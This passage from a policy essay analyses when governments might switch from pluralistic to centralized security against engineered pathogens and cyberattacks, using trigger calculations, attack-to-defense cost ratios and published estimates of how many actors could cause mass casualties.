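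trigger = critical value × 2^(−(lead time + detection delay)/*d*)

This calculation is simple arithmetic and does not come from the Dutch planners. Suppose pluralistic security stops working at 1,000 capable actors, licensing takes 24 months to set up, and the detection delay is six months. The trigger must then be set at the number of actors expected 30 months before the total reaches 1,000. If the number doubles every ten months, it will double three times in that period, so the trigger is 1,000/8 = 125 actors. If it doubles every five months, it will double six times, so the trigger is 1,000/64, or about 16.

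The table gives the trigger for other lead times, with the same critical value and detection delay.

| Doubling time | 24-month lead time | 12-month lead time | 4-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 354 | 536 | 707 |
| 10 months | 125 | 287 | 500 |
| 5 months | 16 | 82 | 250 |

A wrong estimate of the doubling time can make officials act much too late or too early. If they set the trigger at 125 capable actors because they expect the number to double every ten months, but it doubles every five, there will already be 8,000 by the time licensing starts working. If they set it at 16 and the number doubles every ten months, they will act two and a half years earlier than they needed to, and false alarms also do harm.

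The critical value of 1,000 is made up, and the real one could be far higher or lower, but a moderate error here does less damage. If the arrangement would actually hold until there were 2,000 capable actors, the right trigger would also be twice as high, and officials using the lower trigger would act one doubling time too soon.

The bigger problem with a trigger of 16 is that probably nobody could measure a number that low. Suppose estimates below 100 are meaningless. Officials can then wait for a signal only if the detection delay and lead time together are shorter than the time the number takes to grow from 100 to 1,000. That growth takes about 33 months if the number doubles every ten months, which is just enough for the 30 months in the example. If the number doubles every five months, the growth takes only about 17 months, and the new arrangement will be late even if officials act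 on the first meaningful estimate.

In that case, waiting for a signal means accepting that the current arrangement will fail before its replacement is ready. Haasnoot and colleagues recognize the same problem in flood protection. People may have to decide before any signal arrives if a measure takes a long time to build and being late would have severe consequences.

Instead of acting beforehand, governments could shorten the lead time. They could draft the licensing law, register synthesis machines and train inspectors now, leaving only the last four months of work. With a five-month doubling time, the trigger for that last step rises from 16 to 250, which people might be able to measure. A weak signal could be enough to start the preparations, since most are cheap and reversible, while licensing itself would wait for a stronger one. Buterin's off switch for AI chips also requires the slow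 work to be done in advance, which leaves only a quick last step.

Cutting a month from detection moves the trigger as far as cutting a month from the lead time, and it may have fewer drawbacks. For example, a law requiring synthesis companies to report quarterly instead of annually could save several months without giving anyone the power to stop anything.

### A pathways map for the security choice

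The pathways map below is new, like the earlier lists of assumptions, and covers only DNA synthesis. It is based on judgment rather than model runs, and a biosecurity specialist might well draw it differently. "Broad defenses", such as air filters and vaccines that factories can adapt quickly, work against many pathogens at once.

| Line | Terminal | Possible transfers | What would close a transfer |
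|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of customers | Small teams can assemble a dangerous virus from orders that pass the vetting | Licensed providers; broad defenses | Thousands of synthesis machines are already in private hands, so licensing no longer works |
| A few licensed providers | People can build machines that inspectors cannot find | Broad defenses; general surveillance | Nobody paid for defenses while licensing was working |
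| Broad defenses | A pathogen gets past them, or spreads faster than people can update them | Licensed providers; general surveillance | Machines have spread, or a surveillance system would take too long to build |
| General surveillance | Attackers escape it, or the authority uses it for other purposes | Broad defenses; licensed providers | No independent laboratories, companies or courts are left |

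Dutch planners can put either time or a changing condition, such as sea level, on the horizontal axis of a chart. For DNA synthesis, the number of capable actors would be a better axis than the year, because nobody knows how fast that number will grow.

The map has two dead ends. The first is licensing providers without paying for defenses, which eventually forces a government to choose between general surveillance and no protection. The second is general surveillance when nobody outside the authority can build defenses or force it to give up its powers. Both come from steps that are hard to undo, because machines are hard to collect once people own them and powers are hard to take away from officials who control the police. Licensing keeps the most transfers open if it stays limited to one domain and the government uses the time to build defenses.

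People who disagree about long-term policy may still agree on the first step. In the IJsselmeer exercise, Haasnoot and colleagues drew preferred policy routes for people who trust government control, people who put the environment and equality first, and people who trust markets. All three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step. For DNA synthesis, a shared first step might be a register of synthesis machines combined with public money for filters and vaccines. The register would prepare for licensing without starting it, and the money would pay for defenses that pluralists want anyway.

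### Where the comparison with water fails

Unlike a measurement of a river's flow, a security signpost can become less reliable because people rely on it. People planning an attack can change their behavior once they know what inspectors count, for example by splitting one suspicious order among several companies. Officials may also have their own reasons to distort a figure.

Sea level also changes slowly compared with technology. Even the abrupt climate changes that Petersen and colleagues warn about would be slow by that standard. The Atlantic current system that warms Europe would take around 100 years to stop after passing its tipping point. Petersen and colleagues' high-end figure for sea-level rise on the Dutch coast by 2100 is 2.5 meters, in a scenario with very high emissions. Planners don't yet know whether they would get a useful warning of even these changes. *An integrated view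 on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts, and adaptation* (Hermans, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) recommends research into that question and into how institutions would respond to a warning.

The number of capable actors could rise much more suddenly, perhaps from ten to 10,000 within weeks, if somebody published a complete method for making a dangerous virus from common equipment. That is about ten doublings, too fast for any trigger based on the number itself to fire in time. The trigger would have to be an earlier event, such as the first time a small team manages the task in a supervised test. If even that comes too late, only defenses and controls that are already working when the method appears will help.

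## The cost of attack against the cost of defense

Pluralistic security depends on defense staying affordable. The signpost for this is the *attack-to-defense cost ratio*, the attacker's cost divided by the defender's cost of stopping the attack. A falling ratio favors offense. The ratio may fall before the number of capable actors rises, because an attack usually has to get cheap before many people can carry it out. But the ratio is easy to misread, and a mistake could push a society toward central control just as its defenses were about to work.

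### What the ratio measures

Scholars of war developed the measure for conflicts over land. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker must spend $3 million, the ratio is 3:1, which favors defense.

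This definition ties the ratio to what the defender has already spent, and at another level of spending the ratio may be different. Even if $3 million is enough to beat $1 million, $6 million may not be enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, put this in a general form. Let *F*(*A*, *D*) be the success that an attacker who spends *A* can expect against a defender who spends *D*. For a chosen level of success *S*, the ratio is then

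ratio at *D* = (smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*) / *D*

They invert the fraction, so a larger number means an easier attack. Anyone comparing figures from different authors has to check which version each uses.

Anyone who uses this formula has to specify the level of damage as well as the attacker, target and aim. A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct illustrates this with invented countries. Countryland would have to spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to seize half of its territory. To seize all of it, Countryland would only have to match Nationplace's spending, because Nationplace has too few people to hold the whole country. Countryland could win on Stateground's exposed coast by spending half as much as Stateground. The same attacker therefore faces ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:2. For an engineered virus, a usable definition of the cost of attack might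 be the amount five trained biologists would need to spend to kill 100,000 people in a city with air filters in half its public buildings.

The comparison also depends on what counts as spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe list money, military capability and lost utility, which covers everything the attacker gives up. The risk of prison is a large part of an ordinary criminal's lost utility but close to zero for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, so money and skilled labor are safer measures for the worst attackers.

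Defense can succeed even when the ratio of attack cost to defense cost is below 1, since defenders usually have more money and one defense can stop many attacks. Suppose that *n* groups each spend *a* on an attack, and that the defender pays a fixed cost *f* plus *v* for each attempt. The ratio is then *na*/(*f* + *nv*). If *a* is $100,000, *f* is $1 billion and *v* is $10,000, the ratio is about 1:10,000 for one group and about 1:10 for a thousand. Air filters work this way because they cost about the same however many people attack, but criminal investigations don't, because each new case needs more detectives.

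The ratio of total costs can also differ from the ratio of the next dollars each side spends. Suppose the defender has spent $100 million and an attacker needs $300 million to succeed. The average ratio of attacker to defender costs is 3:1. But if the attacker spends another $1 million, the defender may have to add $4 million to stay as safe as before, which is a marginal ratio of 1:4. If both sides keep spending at that rate, the average ratio falls to 1:1 once the attacker has added about $67 million. Someone who looks only at the average would miss how quickly the defender's advantage is shrinking.

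A single reading of either ratio also doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. A ratio of 1:10 is good news for defenders if it has risen from 1:100, but alarming if it has fallen from 10:1.

### Why one number may not exist

The Course Correct argues that the most important misconception about the offense-defense balance is that there is only one. Two rivals have at least two, because either could attack. In the essay's example, Countryland faces a ratio of 3:1 when it attacks Nationplace, but Nationplace is so much better at attacking that its own ratio is 1:6. The *compound* balance, an idea that the essay credits to Glaser and Kaufmann, is the product of the two:

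3:1 × 1:6 = 1:2

The essay concludes that both countries would rather attack. Countryland's costs are three times Nationplace's when Countryland attacks and Nationplace defends, and six times Nationplace's when the roles are reversed. Nationplace has the advantage in both cases, but each country does better relative to the other when it attacks.

This conclusion assumes that Nationplace would spend the same amount in either role. Suppose instead that Nationplace needs $1 billion to defend itself and $4 billion to attack. Countryland then needs $3 billion to attack and $24 billion to defend. The compound balance is still 1:2, but defense is now much cheaper than attack for Nationplace. A compound balance below 1 guarantees only that attack is cheaper for at least one of the two countries. That may still be enough to start a war, and it gives the other country a reason to strike first.

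The compound balance matters most for rival states. The essay accepts that the roles of attacker and defender are fixed when a lone terrorist attacks the public, so the one-way ratio is enough in that case. A government deciding whether to license DNA synthesis providers mainly needs the one-way ratio for small groups.

Defending against one enemy can also make another more dangerous. In the essay, Countryland builds walls that raise Nationplace's ratio from 1:6 to 1:1, so the compound balance between them improves to 3:1. But Stateground has secretly stockpiled contagious biological weapons and had held back only for fear of infecting its own people. The walls reduce that risk, so the balance between Countryland and Stateground drops to perhaps 1:50. The essay uses the geometric mean of the two balances, √(3 × 0.02), to get about 1:4 for the whole system, but notes that nobody has settled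 how to combine such figures.

Any kind of average seems a poor measure of the risk of catastrophic harm. If the ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 10:1 in nine domains and 1:1,000 in a tenth, engineered pathogens, the geometric mean is about 4:1. That looks safe, but anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe can use the tenth domain. The ratio in the worst domain is therefore more useful to a planner than the mean.

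Buterin worries less about offense dominating a single domain. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, excerpted in the forum post *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, he says this "isn't a failure condition" because domains where defense dominates can compensate. For example, cannons made castles useless, yet physical warfare as a whole may not favor attack more than it did a thousand years ago. A commenter under the post objects that strong cyber defense doesn't protect against a pathogen, and asks how the overall balance in physical warfare could be unclear when nuclear weapons exist.

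Strong defense in one domain can make up for weak defense in another if an attack has to pass through both. The costs of the steps add up, so one expensive step can protect against the whole attack. For example, good cyber defense would help against a group that has to steal a pathogen's design from a laboratory's computers. It would not help against a group that already has the design, so the commenter is right about that case. If attackers can choose between several routes, they will take the cheapest, and making the others more expensive achieves little.

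Defenses that limit the damage after an attack can also compensate for weaknesses elsewhere. Buterin says that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so villages with their own electricity and food production would lose fewer people. This would raise the cost of causing a given number of deaths, which is a reason to fix the level of damage before measuring the ratio.

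### How the ratio changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe find that in several kinds of conflict, when attackers and defenders both spend more, the extra spending first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, but a wall along the whole border may stop the attack. France had a similar problem in 1940, when its fortified Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

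Their model of cyberattacks concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that the developers and users do not know about. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws and each unit of effort finds one. The attacker and the defender search independently, and any flaw the defender finds gets fixed. If the attacker makes *A* units of effort and the defender *D*, neither more than *N*, the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

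*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each spend one unit of effort, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 when each side spends five units and falls back to 0.9 when each spends nine. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. At higher levels of effort, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few for the attacker to use.

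The same formula, from Garfinkel and Dafoe, gives the attack-to-defense ratio. The table assumes 100 flaws and an attacker who needs to find one usable flaw on average. Its figures follow from the formula, but the calculation of the marginal effect is new.

| Defender's effort | Effort the attacker needs | Attack-to-defense ratio | Extra attack effort that one more unit of defense forces |
|---|---|---|---|
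| 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 75 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

The average ratio falls by more than half before it recovers, and is the same at 10 units of defense as at 90. Someone who watched it fall between 10 and 50 units might conclude that defense was hopeless and centralize just before the trend turned. The marginal effect of defensive spending, shown in the last column, rises from the start, so in this model it gives an earlier and better signal than the average ratio.

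The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers keep releasing new software. If they add flaws faster than defenders find them, the conditions in the later rows never occur. However, attackers and defenders who use similar automated tools might find more of the same flaws, which would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-run effect of better tools is unclear, but that better tools would favor defense in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

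The pattern does not hold in every conflict. It appears if, among other conditions, a defender can eventually cover every point of attack and a covered point is nearly safe, though Garfinkel and Dafoe note that it could also appear without these conditions. They doubt that full coverage is possible for missile defense, because interceptors miss and large numbers of them would get in each other's way. In their missile defense model, doubling both sides' missiles doubles the number that hit the target, so greater spending by both sides always helps the attacker.

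They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. If every possible virus needs its own vaccine, defenders probably can't protect against all of them, since attackers can keep altering the virus. But viruses reach people by only a few routes, such as air, food and touch, so defenses that cover these routes could perhaps become complete enough to give defenders the advantage. Spending on vaccines for known viruses would not show whether this is possible, so planners would have to measure the two kinds of defense separately.

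### A cost ratio as a trigger: missile defense in 1985

US nuclear policy in the 1980s offers a precedent for using a marginal cost ratio to decide when to change a security arrangement. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union prevented nuclear attack mainly by threatening to retaliate. President Reagan wanted a missile shield instead, and created the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to research one. His adviser Paul Nitze worked out how defenses might replace retaliation. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Nitze's speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, the two countries would make radical cuts in offensive nuclear weapons over ten years, rely increasingly on non-nuclear defenses, and perhaps eventually eliminate nuclear weapons.

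In the same speech, Nitze said the defenses had to work, survive an attack on themselves, and be "cost-effective at the margin". The nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) describes these three conditions as criteria for deployment. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, explains that the last condition required new offensive systems to cost the Soviets more than the defenses against them cost the United States, which means a marginal attack-to-defense cost ratio above 1. Without this condition, the Soviets could have answered each new layer of defense by building more missiles.

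A calculation with the missile model shows how demanding the condition was. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of destroying its missile, and every missile that gets through hits its target. If the defender fires two interceptors at each of 100 missiles, 25 get through. If the attacker doubles the number of missiles to 200, the defender needs 600 interceptors, three for each missile, to keep the number of hits at 25. The defender has to add 400 interceptors to offset 100 more missiles, so the defense is cost-effective at the margin only if an interceptor costs less than a quarter as much as a missile. After another doubling, it would have to cost less than a fifth as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the model to a warship rather than a shield over a continent, but imperfect interceptors cause the same problem in both cases.

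Supporters of the shield disliked Nitze's conditions. Daniel Graham, a retired general who led the lobbying group High Frontier, claimed that Nitze had included them to kill SDI. General William Burns, who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, replied that Nitze meant them to stop only an imprudent deployment before anyone knew whether the system would work.

The two sides also disagreed about relative costs. A Soviet source claimed in January 1985 that highly effective countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 per cent as much as the shield. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* calls this claim extreme and argues that the cost ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose SDI, because costs keep changing with technology and doctrine. Both sides had a reason to favor their own figures, and neither could measure the shield's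 cost because it had not been built.

The Cold War ended before the United States had a shield ready to deploy, so no one can know whether a president would have obeyed Nitze's condition. Nitze was right to announce it before the evidence was in, and the same practice matters for any switch in security arrangements. It meant his opponents had to argue against the condition openly instead of quietly choosing a convenient one later. But he didn't specify who would estimate the costs, and the dispute shifted to that question.

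### When leaders misread the balance

Before the First World War, European leaders wrongly believed that new technology would make wars fast and decisive, so they adopted offensive plans. Scholars call this belief the "cult of the offensive". The war turned into years of attrition, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say people often attribute this to machine guns and barbed wire having shifted the balance toward defense. Leaders knew about both inventions, which existed well before 1914, but misjudged their effect when large armies used them against each other.

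The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that offense dominance is "more often imagined than real". He says the balance between offense and defense depends on technology, military doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances. A list of weapon prices would have left out most of these factors in 1914. Tests of a whole attack against a whole defense would probably cover more of them, although they cannot include alliances.

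Such a belief can help bring about the danger it describes, because a state that expects the attacker to win has a reason to attack first. Scholars disagree about how strong this effect is. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention James Fearon's argument that an advantage for offense makes a war's outcome less predictable, which may deter cautious leaders from starting one. When people choose between centralized and pluralistic security, a false belief that offense has the advantage could lead them to accept general surveillance they never needed, and a monopoly would leave outsiders little chance to disprove that belief.

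People can also overestimate defense. The Course Correct describes a "cult of the defensive" today among people who expect innovation alone to make attacks with AI or biotechnology too costly. It recommends combining careful work on defenses with alliances, investigations and institutions that can stop threats. The example of 1914 shows the danger of misjudging the balance between attack and defense, but it doesn't show that defense is generally stronger than it looks.

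### Evidence from cyberattacks

Computer security provides far more data than engineered pandemics do, but the data do not yield a single ratio of attack cost to defense cost. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one from the literature, and added 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. He then considered how different levels of AI progress would affect each argument and claim. He found 44 likely effects, but no single answer to whether AI helps offense or defense overall. The assessments are his own judgments, which he calls preliminary.

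Cost estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude, the difference between $1,000 and $1 billion, according to an earlier report that Lohn co-wrote. Some of this variation presumably reflects differences between a teenager's prank and a military operation, so a single cost figure for "a cyberattack" means little. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero days in Windows, while many criminals need only a stolen password.

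Huntley and Shives point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* that states can also develop offensive cyber capabilities almost invisibly. They conclude that nobody can say which side dominates except in a specific context and period. They cite the analyst Martin Libicki, who argued in 2009 that each extra dollar of offense required far more than a dollar of extra defense to restore the previous level of security. By that estimate, cyber defense failed Nitze's marginal test. But Libicki also thought that the figures might reflect the low level of conflict at the time. If so, the model of zero days offers one possible explanation, since in that model extra defense achieves least when defenders have done little so far.

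Total spending on defense is a poor substitute for the ratio between the marginal costs of attack and defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a projection of $213 billion for worldwide spending on cyber defense in 2025. The figure is high partly because so many computers need protection, and it would stay high even if each attack were difficult. It also doesn't show how unevenly organizations spend. Large technology companies can look for flaws with the newest tools, as Google did when it used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed it before release.

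Most organizations are far below this level. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. A UK government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy to apply security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. The 32 per cent figure counts policies, so it doesn't show how quickly businesses actually install updates.

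Murphy and Stone also cite a 2017 RAND study in which it took about three weeks on average to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack. At that speed, a business that updates within two weeks is usually safe from attackers who start work when the update comes out. If AI cuts that time to two days, the same practice leaves the business exposed for twelve days each time. Murphy and Stone therefore argue that catching up with today's best defenders will not be enough. Faster AI-assisted patching could help, but only organizations that install the patches would benefit.

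Cheaper attacks would also put more organizations at risk. Murphy and Stone think many weak organizations have escaped so far because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 10 per cent chance of earning $20,000. The expected gain is $2,000, so an attack that costs $5,000 would not be worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's defenses have not changed.

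A test against well-defended systems could miss attackers' gains against ordinary ones, so a cyber signpost needs at least two measurements, one for the best defenders and one for ordinary defenders. If only ordinary defenders are losing ground, better defenses exist and the problem is getting people to use them. A government could respond with subsidies or minimum standards, which are much milder than central control over computing. If attackers keep gaining even against defenders who spend heavily and update quickly, the case for a chokepoint is stronger.

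None of this measures the danger from pathogens. Murphy and Stone note that a cyberattack needs only a laptop, while a new biological weapon needs access to a laboratory. Cyber results may show how quickly AI replaces skilled labor, but they are little help in estimating the cost of making or stopping a pathogen.

### Readings that would count for each arrangement

The most useful measurement would probably be a fixed test, with the same target and goal, that independent teams repeat every few months. One team attempts a harmless version of the attack while another defends, and both record the money and hours they spend. The absolute costs might be wrong by a large factor, but if the error is similar in every round, the trend would still be roughly right. The organizers should also vary the defender's budget, since only this shows the marginal ratio, which is how much each extra dollar of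 defense adds to the cost of attack.

| Reading | Counts toward | What to check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra dollar of attack demands several dollars of defense, even after years of heavy defensive spending | Centralized security | Whether inspectors could see the attack in preparation |
| Stopping one catastrophic attack costs more than governments will pay | Centralized security | Whether a shared defense could spread the cost over many threats |
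| Each extra dollar of defense forces attackers to spend more than the last one did | Pluralistic security | Whether the gain lasts when new software or equipment appears |
| Ordinary targets, as well as the best-defended ones, cost more to attack each year | Pluralistic security | Whether attackers have simply moved to a cheaper route |
| Attacks get cheaper while defenders have spent little | Neither | How much a well-funded defense achieves in a trial |
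| The average over many domains improves | Neither | The cheapest route to a catastrophe |

The ratio of attack cost to defense cost supports centralized security only if the attack could kill very many people. A ratio that favors credit card thieves is expensive, but it does not justify general surveillance. Measurements of the ratio are also stronger evidence if they come from several teams with different interests, given what happened to the estimates for missile defense.

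A trigger based on the ratio must allow for lead time, as must one based on the number of capable actors, but it has to be set above the critical value because the danger comes from a fall. Suppose pluralistic security fails when the ratio for a certain virus drops to 1:200, and the ratio halves every ten months. If detection and preparation take 30 months in total, the ratio will halve three times, so the trigger has to be 1:25. A tenfold error in the estimated cost of the attack would move the date of the trigger by about 33 months. That is longer than the time allowed for detection and preparation, so a government with only rough cost estimates should not use the ratio alone to decide when to centralize.

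## How many actors could cause mass casualties

Besides the cost ratio, a government can track the number of actors capable of causing mass casualties. The earlier trigger calculation used invented figures for this number. For engineered viruses, published estimates range from over a thousand people to about 180,000, or nearly a million if AI tools become much more helpful. Much of the spread comes from different definitions of "capable".

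### Who counts as capable

To cause mass casualties, an actor needs knowledge, materials, practical skill and enough time undetected to finish the attack, and lacking any one of them is enough to stop it. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, calls the complete set the "full stack". He notes that designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, but that only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilization with such weapons.

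Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the think tank GovAI, counts people acting alone or in very small groups. He estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a PhD in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt bioterrorism. Perhaps 20 per cent of them could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and about two-thirds of those would also get past practical obstacles such as the police, which leaves roughly 20,000. Adding people with less training brings his total to 89,000, with a 90 per cent range of 23,000 to 405,000.

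These percentages are judgments. Some experts told Righetti that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. He also guesses that, of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would last three months and 8 per cent would last a year. A tool that cut the work from a year to three months would therefore mean that about four times as many of them persisted to the end.

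Nearly all the people who could cause mass casualties are scientists and engineers who would never hurt anyone. We have to distinguish capability from intent because different measures affect them. Restricting materials reduces the number of people who could attack, while police work and mental health care reduce the chance that one of them tries.

### The basic model and its weak points

Suppose there are *N* capable actors and each attacks in a given year with probability *q*, independently of the others. (The deterrence inequality in the opening section used *q* for something else, the chance of being identified.) The chance that nobody attacks is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attack is

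1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If each actor's yearly chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack (*q*) is 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance of at least one attack is about 10 per cent with 1,000 actors and 63 per cent with 10,000. It is also 63 per cent for 1,000 actors over ten years, because more time has the same effect as more actors. While the risk is low, it is close to the number of actors (*N*) multiplied by *q*, so halving either number roughly halves the risk. The chance levels off as it approaches 100 per cent, but the expected number of attacks keeps rising with the number of actors, and would be ten a year with 100,000.

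The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are illustrations.

| Assumption | Yearly chance, *N* = 1,000 | Yearly chance, *N* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same *q* of 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| One actor in 1,000 has a *q* of 10%, the rest zero | 10% | 65% |
| *q* is 1 in 1,000 in one year out of ten, otherwise zero | 6% | 10% |
| Only one attempt in five succeeds | 2% | 18% |
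| *q* rises in proportion to *N* | 10% | almost 100% |

Differences in how dangerous actors are barely change the overall risk, but they should change how a government responds. If ten people out of 10,000 account for all the danger, finding those ten is far more useful than taking equipment away from thousands of others.

Correlated motives make the risk easier to misjudge. In the table's third row, the average *q* and the expected number of attacks are the same as in the first, but ten years' worth of attacks arrive in one year. Righetti describes terrorism as coming in waves, with jihadist attacks in the West rising from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. Under the third row's assumption, 10,000 actors would have about a one in three chance of carrying out no attacks for a decade, compared with about 1 in 20,000 if they acted independently. A decade without attacks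 is therefore weak evidence of safety, and defenses that could handle one attack a year might collapse if ten came in the same year.

Failed attempts lower the risk and can also give warning if somebody notices them. Weaker deterrence raises the risk. Investigators can question everyone who could have carried out an attack if there are only fifty such people, but with 50,000 the attacker has a better chance of escaping, and more people may be tempted. The proportional rise in the last row is an extreme case, and nobody knows how quickly deterrence weakens. If it held, each doubling of *N* would quadruple the expected number of attacks, and the trigger would have to be well below the one calculated from *N* alone.

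### Why published estimates differ

Sotos uses almost exactly the basic model. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. He assumes that the first attack ends the civilization, so the median survival time is about 0.7/(*N* × *q*) years. To estimate *N*, he searched PubMed for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015 and found about 180,000 people who had written five or more. With a *q* of 1 in 10 million, the median is about 39 years.

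The count is a stand-in for people who could use some future technique, and Sotos says that far fewer engineer organisms today. He also assumes the value of *q*. The result is so bleak because every attack in his model succeeds. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013) that gave 10 billion people the means of attack, also with a *q* of 1 in 10 million, and still found an average of 8,000 years before extinction. Each attack in Cooper's model killed about half the population, and he counted humanity as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people remained.

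*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) examines whether most biological risk comes from the many actors with few resources or the few with a great deal. In its model, an attacker has to succeed at a series of independent steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each. The paper concludes that the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

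Suppose, to simplify, that a state laboratory has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each step of an attack and an amateur has 50 per cent, with 1,000 equally willing amateurs for every such laboratory. If the attack takes 15 steps, the laboratory is about 15 times as likely to be the source as all the amateurs together. If it takes five, the amateurs together are about 40 times as likely as the laboratory. Montague (2023) notes that one step much harder than the rest could overturn Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion, a qualification they also raised. Help with the hardest step could therefore affect *N* enormously, while help with an easy step would hardly affect it.

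In the biologist Kevin Esvelt's view, the number of actors who could cause mass casualties, *N*, can jump overnight when researchers publish the identity of a virus that could cause a pandemic. According to the summary of *Delay, Detect, Defend*, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published in 2022, nobody yet knows of a credible virus that could cause a new pandemic, but more than 1,000 people could assemble one once researchers publicly identified it. The full paper projects that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people will have the information to start a pandemic alone. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) therefore argued for minimizing both the number of known pandemic viruses and the number of people able to acquire them.

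Righetti uses a much larger *N* than Esvelt's first figure but assumes very low rates of intent. Drawing on comparisons such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, he assumes that each year 0.3 per million biologists with PhDs, and 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates, would try to make a virus as a weapon. If a fifth of the attacks lead to sustained spread, the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people is about 0.15 per cent.

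| Author | Who counts | Number | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotos | People with five or more papers on genetic techniques | About 180,000 | Every attack ends civilization |
| Sandberg and Nelson | Actors of every size, ranked by power | No count | How many steps an attack needs |
| Esvelt | People who could assemble a publicly identified pandemic virus | Over 1,000, later tens of thousands | Whether anyone identifies such a virus |
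| Righetti | Lone actors with the money, skill and ability to avoid being stopped | 89,000 | Very low intent |

Sotos and Righetti disagree less than they appear to about how likely an attempt is. Sotos's figures imply a 1.8 per cent chance each year, and Righetti's imply 0.75 per cent. They disagree mainly about what happens after an attempt.

The uncertainty about *q* is larger. In Righetti's survey of specialists and forecasters, the highest estimates for biologists were around 100 per million, the same as the 1 in 10,000 in the basic example. That is more than 300 times his own figure. At that rate, 20,000 capable biologists would make about two attempts a year. He thinks some respondents misread the question, and he may be right, but nobody can show that his own figure is accurate either. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism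 mostly to technical limits and predicts that many people and groups would be motivated if the means became widely available. If so, today's *q* is a poor guide to what *q* would be in a world with more capable actors.

Counting individuals also leaves out organizations. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former US defense official, and Cassidy Nelson, who argue that the focus on a lone terrorist with a virus leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Adding a few dozen states and groups would hardly change *N*, but by Sandberg and Nelson's reasoning they could account for most of the risk as long as attacks remain difficult.

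### How quickly AI capabilities spread

No agency can count the people who could make a weapon (*N*), so planners have to watch indicators that probably move with that number. One is how long *open-weight* AI models take to match closed ones. A closed model runs on its developer's systems, so the developer can monitor or ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer cannot take it back.

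In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January on its general capabilities index. That was up slightly from three months in October 2025. In computer attacks, the lag has shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

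Newer results make the trend less clear. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed the best open-weight model as six to seven months behind on cyber. The institute and its US counterpart also found the open-weight model Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The forum post *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, so a change of a month or two in the lag is too small to act on.

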